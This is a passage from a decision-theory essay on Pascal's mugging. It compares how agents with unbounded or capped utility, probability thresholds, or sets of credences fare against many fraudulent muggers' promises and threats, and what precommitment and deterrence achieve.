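| Unbounded utility | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| Utility capped at 1,000 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Utility capped at 10 billion | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| Threshold of one in a million for each decision | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Threshold of one in a million for the whole policy | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
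| Credences from zero to one in a billion, cautious rule | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same credences, permissive rule | May do either | Refuses | May do either |

The agent with the high cap benefits most from the strategic argument. It values even the largest promise at 10 billion units, so with *q* at one in a billion its *M* cannot exceed 10 units, and three frauds are enough to make it commit to refusing. Unlike the unbounded agent, it would keep that commitment if the muggers promised more. The agent with the low cap would refuse even without this argument.

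The permissive agent also gains some protection. When at most one of the 10,000 muggers can be honest, paying them all is worth between −50,000 and −49,000 units, so refusing is better under every probability function. A promise of 10¹⁵ would raise the top of that range to about 950,000 and make paying permissible again.

An agent that applies the threshold to whole policies can end up committing to pay. With 10,000 independent offers, the chance that at least one is honest is about one in 100,000, ten times the threshold. The agent therefore cannot ignore the prize, and it scores the policy of paying at about 9.95 million units. It would refuse every offer if it applied the threshold to each one as it came, so it has a reason to bind itself to pay, or to follow its plan resolutely.

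Slightly more than 1,000 independent offers are enough to lift the combined chance that at least one mugger is honest above the agent's threshold. Suppose 500 muggers would come if they expected a refusal and 10,000 if they expected payment. The agent would then want a reputation for paying, because that reputation would attract enough offers to pass the threshold. But if all 10,000 muggers belonged to a single gang, either all honest or all fraudulent, the combined chance would still be one in a billion and the agent would refuse.

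Pruss considers the long run the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities, since everyone should give some non-negligible credence to living forever. He thinks that trimming the extremes, much as Armstrong's agent does, can answer this objection. But if the muggers are independent, an agent that applied this trimming to its whole future would eventually expect enough offers to make it pay.

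The same could happen if each of the 10,000 offers went to a different person. According to a summary, Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives reasons for considering our collective probability of making a difference instead of each individual's. The paper is about preventing human extinction, but a group of people with this threshold who applied the idea to muggers would have a reason to commit to paying.

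### Threats

Committing to refuse works better against threats than against promises. An agent that refuses an honest promise loses the promised reward. But someone able to carry out a threat may make it only because he expects his target to give in, so a commitment to refuse can deter real threats as well as fraudulent ones.

Suppose that muggers threaten a loss of 10¹⁵ units, that the chance of meeting a genuine mugger is one in a billion, and that paying prevents the loss. If the agent is known to pay, 10,000 frauds take a total of 50,000 units from it. If it commits to refuse and the chance of a genuine threat stays the same, its expected loss is a million units, so an unbounded maximiser prefers to pay. But if the commitment deters 99% of genuine muggers, the expected loss from refusing falls to 10,000 units, and the maximiser commits to refuse.

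If a commitment to refuse deterred all muggers who make threats, the size of the threat would no longer matter, because nobody would be left to carry it out. The size of a promise would still matter, since refusing always loses more when the honest payoff is larger. Deterrence also has to be complete. If a one-in-100-billion chance remains that somebody will carry out the threat regardless, the maximiser again prefers a policy of paying when the threat is above 5 × 10¹⁵. The muggers also have to learn of the commitment before they decide whether to make a threat.

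Agents with a low bound on utility or a probability threshold of one in a million would ignore a one-in-a-billion threat without committing in advance. The cautious agent has the most to gain from deterrence, because it judges threats by its highest credence in them and so gives in. But deterrence has to work under every probability function in its set. If one function assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to a mugger who would carry out his threat whatever the agent had committed to, the worst case for refusing is still an expected loss of a million units, and the agent commits to pay.
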